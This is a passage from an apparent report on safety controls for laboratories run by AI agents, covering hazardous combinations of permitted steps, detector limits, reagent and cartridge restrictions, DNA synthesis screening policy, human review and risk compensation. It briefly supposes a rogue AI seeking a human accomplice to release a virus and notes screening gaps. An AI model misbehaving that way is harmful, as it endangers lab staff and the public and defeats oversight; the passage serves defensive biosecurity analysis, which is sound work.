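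Steps that the agent is allowed to take individually can also combine into a hazard. For example, one experiment rinses an oxidising acid into the waste bottle, and the next day another rinses in a solvent. Both rinses are on the list of permitted commands, and a software gate that checks one program at a time would approve both. The two liquids react in the capped bottle, and the gas bursts it overnight. The limiter does not detect the reaction because its probe is in the reactor, a metre away.

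A release can be too slow to reach the trip point. A detector for flammable vapour might trip at 10% of the lowest concentration that burns, which for toluene is about 1,100 parts per million. The US workplace limit for breathing toluene is 200 parts per million, averaged over eight hours. With a steady leak into well-mixed air, the concentration settles at

leak rate ÷ ventilation rate.

Suppose a poorly ventilated room gets 25 cubic metres of fresh air an hour, and a joint leaks 44 ml of toluene an hour, which makes about 0.01 cubic metres of vapour. After a few hours the concentration settles at 0.01 ÷ 25, or 400 parts per million. People who work there all day breathe about twice the limit, and the detector never trips. A detector set to 200 would trip needlessly whenever someone opened a solvent bottle, so adding a second instrument that averages exposure over the day would work better.

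An experiment can also fail without hurting anyone or damaging anything. In Google's dye experiment, described earlier, each transfer carried forward about 70% of the dye instead of half. Over five such steps, the last well would hold 17% of the starting concentration (0.7⁵) instead of 3% (0.5⁵), more than five times too much. With a drug in place of the dye, the agent would badly misjudge how strong the drug is. King warns that attackers who got into a laboratory's software could cause such errors on purpose, slightly changing incubation temperatures or reagent concentrations to invalidate years of research.

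A false result may also become a safety problem later, for example if someone uses it to set a trip point. Including a sample with a known answer in every batch catches many such errors and uses only one well.

### Physical limits on materials

Physical measures cannot detect that a product is dangerous, but they can limit how much of it the agent can make and control whether it leaves the equipment.

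A locked reagent store keeps chemicals away from the agent until a person fetches them. It can also keep incompatible chemicals apart. If oxidisers and solvents are never in the robot's racks in the same week, and staff change the waste bottle in between, no sequence of commands can mix them. But someone has to decide what to lock away, and ordinary reagents left outside can still react with each other.

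A cartridge that holds a fixed amount limits the worst release. Suppose a volatile reagent is dangerous above 10 mg per cubic metre of air, and the room holds 50 cubic metres. Even if a whole cartridge evaporates, the average concentration cannot exceed that level as long as the cartridge holds no more than

10 × 50 = 500 mg.

The air close to a spill will be much more contaminated than average, so the cartridge should be much smaller than the average alone would suggest. The limit on cartridge size also fails if a robot can load the next cartridge by itself, or if the reaction turns the reagent into something more toxic.

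Some instruments, like the oven at Duke, can stay unconnected to the agent. A DNA synthesiser and a large reactor are good candidates because either would greatly expand what the agent could make.

Requiring a person to release material is often more practical than requiring a person to read recipes. At the OpenAI and Ginkgo collaboration's rate of about 600 compositions a day, a person would need to release only three cartridges a day if each lasted for 200 compositions, which leaves time to ask what each cartridge is for. Products can also be held in a locked, ventilated chamber until someone has checked an analysis of them. Holding products this way is the one physical measure that helps with an unexpected toxic product, and it helps only if the analysis can detect the product.

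*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests putting a security module in the controller of a desktop DNA printer or chemical synthesiser to block any job that lacks a signed code from a certified source. The module would work like an interlock that checks a signature instead of a temperature. But the signature proves only who approved the job, so someone still has to judge whether the job is dangerous.

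### What needs screening, access control or review

A hardware stop cannot catch an experiment whose purpose or product is harmful, because the equipment's sensors measure neither. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, makes this point about AutoDNA, a Shanghai laboratory where AI agents turn written requests into molecular biology experiments. AutoDNA simulates the instrument code before running it, which might catch an attempt to measure a sample before it is in the instrument. But a harmful experiment could pass the same check, because its code may contain no mistakes. Turner recommends screening proposed experiments before they run, controlling who has access and recording who authorised the work. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, agrees that the laboratory would need its own biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorisation and a way to pause experiments in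 progress.

#### Orders for DNA

Screening is most developed at companies that make DNA to order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that these companies compare the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check the customer, and then fill, delay or reject the order. Synthesis is a natural place for a check because a design on a computer has to go through it to become a molecule. However, *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) describes screening between digital design and physical execution as still largely voluntary.

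Most screening systems look for similarity to known hazards, and Chan and colleagues report that these systems did not reliably detect variants of harmful proteins produced by AI design tools. The researchers who found this disclosed it responsibly, and revised methods did much better. A company also knows only about its own orders, so it can miss a pattern spread over several suppliers. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend checking what a sequence does as well as what it resembles, and sharing information between companies.

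Benchtop DNA synthesisers are harder to control because a laboratory that owns one may never send the full sequence to an outside company, so the machine itself has to screen it. Chan and colleagues say this would require screening that users cannot tamper with, secure user authorisation, audit records, regular updates, and detection of risks spread across short fragments. If a laboratory lets an agent use such a machine, the simplest precaution is to keep authorisation with a person.

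The rules for DNA screening are changing quickly. In the United States, the National Science and Technology Council's standard was due to switch from screening sequences by resemblance to screening them by function on 13 October 2026. Eleven days earlier, Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, noted that the promised guidance had not appeared. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, only Congress can extend the new federal policy beyond federally funded science. A bill before the Senate, S. 3741, would require gene-synthesis providers to screen both orders and customers (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*).

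National rules also leave gaps abroad. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34%, so a customer refused in one country may be able to order from another. Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, because she finds parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to the US market.

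Even if screening of synthetic DNA orders met the field's own targets, it would leave a lot to other safeguards. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. More than 80% of companies that supply synthetic DNA or benchtop devices would screen orders and customers, and 90% of providers would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of companies screen and 90% of those recognise a dangerous order, a company picked at random has a 72% chance of stopping it. That is useful, but it gives a PFD of 0.28, well short of SIL 1. Another goal is to keep people from finding out which companies would let an order through.

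#### People as reviewers

Unlike a check against a sequence database, human review can take an experiment's purpose into account. Under a US policy announced in July 2026, institutions with federal life-science funding are expected to assess all their proposed and ongoing life-science research for certain dangerous outcomes, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. Approving a project description once is not enough when an agent keeps changing its experiments. Reviewers would do better to approve a range of organisms, materials and goals, and have the software refer anything outside that range back to them.

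Adding a human reviewer does not automatically improve a decision. King cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. The losses were especially common in decision-making. King also warns that human review can become perfunctory. It may help if reviewers record their own view of a request before they read the agent's justification.

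### How far physical work still limits harm

If dangerous work still needs skilled people to do it by hand, an AI system that gives bad advice or misbehaves can do only limited harm. Researchers disagree about how much protection this offers.

The most direct evidence that it does comes from a randomised study of 153 people, reviewed by Chan and colleagues. Novices with access to language models from mid-2025 were not significantly better at completing a set of virology-related laboratory tasks, although they made modestly more progress on the intermediate steps. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* offers an explanation. Biologists learn at the bench by failing repeatedly under someone with years of experience, and written instructions leave out much of what they learn there.

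Robots might take over the skilled manual work, but they still need a lot of human help. At AutoDNA, people built the laboratory, prepared the reagents, restocked supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. The Effective Altruism Forum post *no there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* counts only a handful of commercial cloud laboratories, which run customers' experiments remotely on automated equipment. One reportedly charges more than $250,000 a year. Customers have to work with the company's staff to get a protocol running, and the staff will ask what it is for.

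Accounts of an experiment can overstate how automated it was. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* describes GPT-5 as operating the Ginkgo experiments autonomously, but the forum post points out that Ginkgo's engineers had to adjust reagents by hand. Le Cong, a Stanford University researcher who develops AI systems for laboratories, told GEN, a biotechnology magazine, that a rogue AI would still need a human accomplice to get a virus made and released.

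Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments that rely on this barrier may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can acquire practical skills, but it involved chemistry rather than biology and does not show how many others tried and failed. The Belfer Center argues more broadly that language models can substitute for knowledge that once took decades of experience to gain.

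There is also evidence that automation is taking over some of the handling. In ABC-Bench, a benchmark that Chan and colleagues discuss, every agent tested beat the median human expert on tasks that included programming laboratory robots. In three experiments on real equipment, scripts from OpenAI's o4-mini-high directed a pipetting robot to assemble DNA with the expected sequences. Another system, BioMARS, used a two-armed robot to grow cells, with results comparable to manual work. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said in its October update that people were still essential in cloud laboratories, but that partial automation might spread skills that had served as barriers to weapons development.

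None of these studies tested whether an untrained person could take a hazardous project from start to finish in an automated laboratory. The randomised study tested novices who worked by hand and used older models, so it is weak evidence about a laboratory where a robot does the pipetting. The robot demonstrations involved limited tasks on equipment that people had set up. For now, the case that human handling still matters is stronger, because people were needed somewhere in every system described here.

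But nobody designed or maintains this barrier. Laboratories remove part of it when they install a better gripper or an automatic refill, usually for good reasons and without a safety review. A laboratory should therefore count human handling as a protection only where it has decided to keep a person and that person knows what the material is, because a technician who swaps an unlabelled cartridge is not checking anything. The forum post describes contract research organisations, where people do the work by hand, as a greater concern than cloud laboratories.

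### Whether a visible stop encourages more freedom

The false confidence discussed earlier could lead to risk compensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. In a laboratory, managers who see a red button and an over-temperature limiter might let the agent run overnight, choose its own reagents or skip approvals. This effect of hardware stops is conjecture. King notes that people can become less vigilant after an AI system repeatedly gives accurate outputs, and Cong suspects that people connecting AI to important systems may trust it too much, but neither claim is about interlocks. Hardware stops could even make managers more cautious, since frequent trips would show them how often the agent makes mistakes.

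The possible cost is easy to illustrate. Without a stop, the example reactor's 0.5 demands a year and its enclosure give 0.05 fires a year in the room. Suppose it also causes 0.01 toxic releases a year, for a total of 0.06 accidents. The laboratory fits a stop that fails dangerously once in 25 years, which limits fires to 0.004 a year by the earlier calculation. Reassured, it lets the agent run five times as many experiments and drops a chemist's review that had been catching half of the toxic products. Releases rise to

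0.01 × 5 × 2 = 0.1 a year,

and the total to about 0.104. The risk per experiment has fallen by about two-thirds, but the people in the room face more accidents a year than before.

*Safe-SDL* proposes reducing supervision after a period without incidents, which could add to the problem. When a hardware stop trips and prevents a fire, there is no accident to record, so a careless agent can look safe. Counting every genuine trip as an incident avoids this.

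A laboratory can also give the agent new freedoms only where a hardware stop covers the hazard involved. A temperature limiter is a reasonable basis for letting the agent choose temperatures without approval, but not for letting it choose reagents, order DNA or release its own products.
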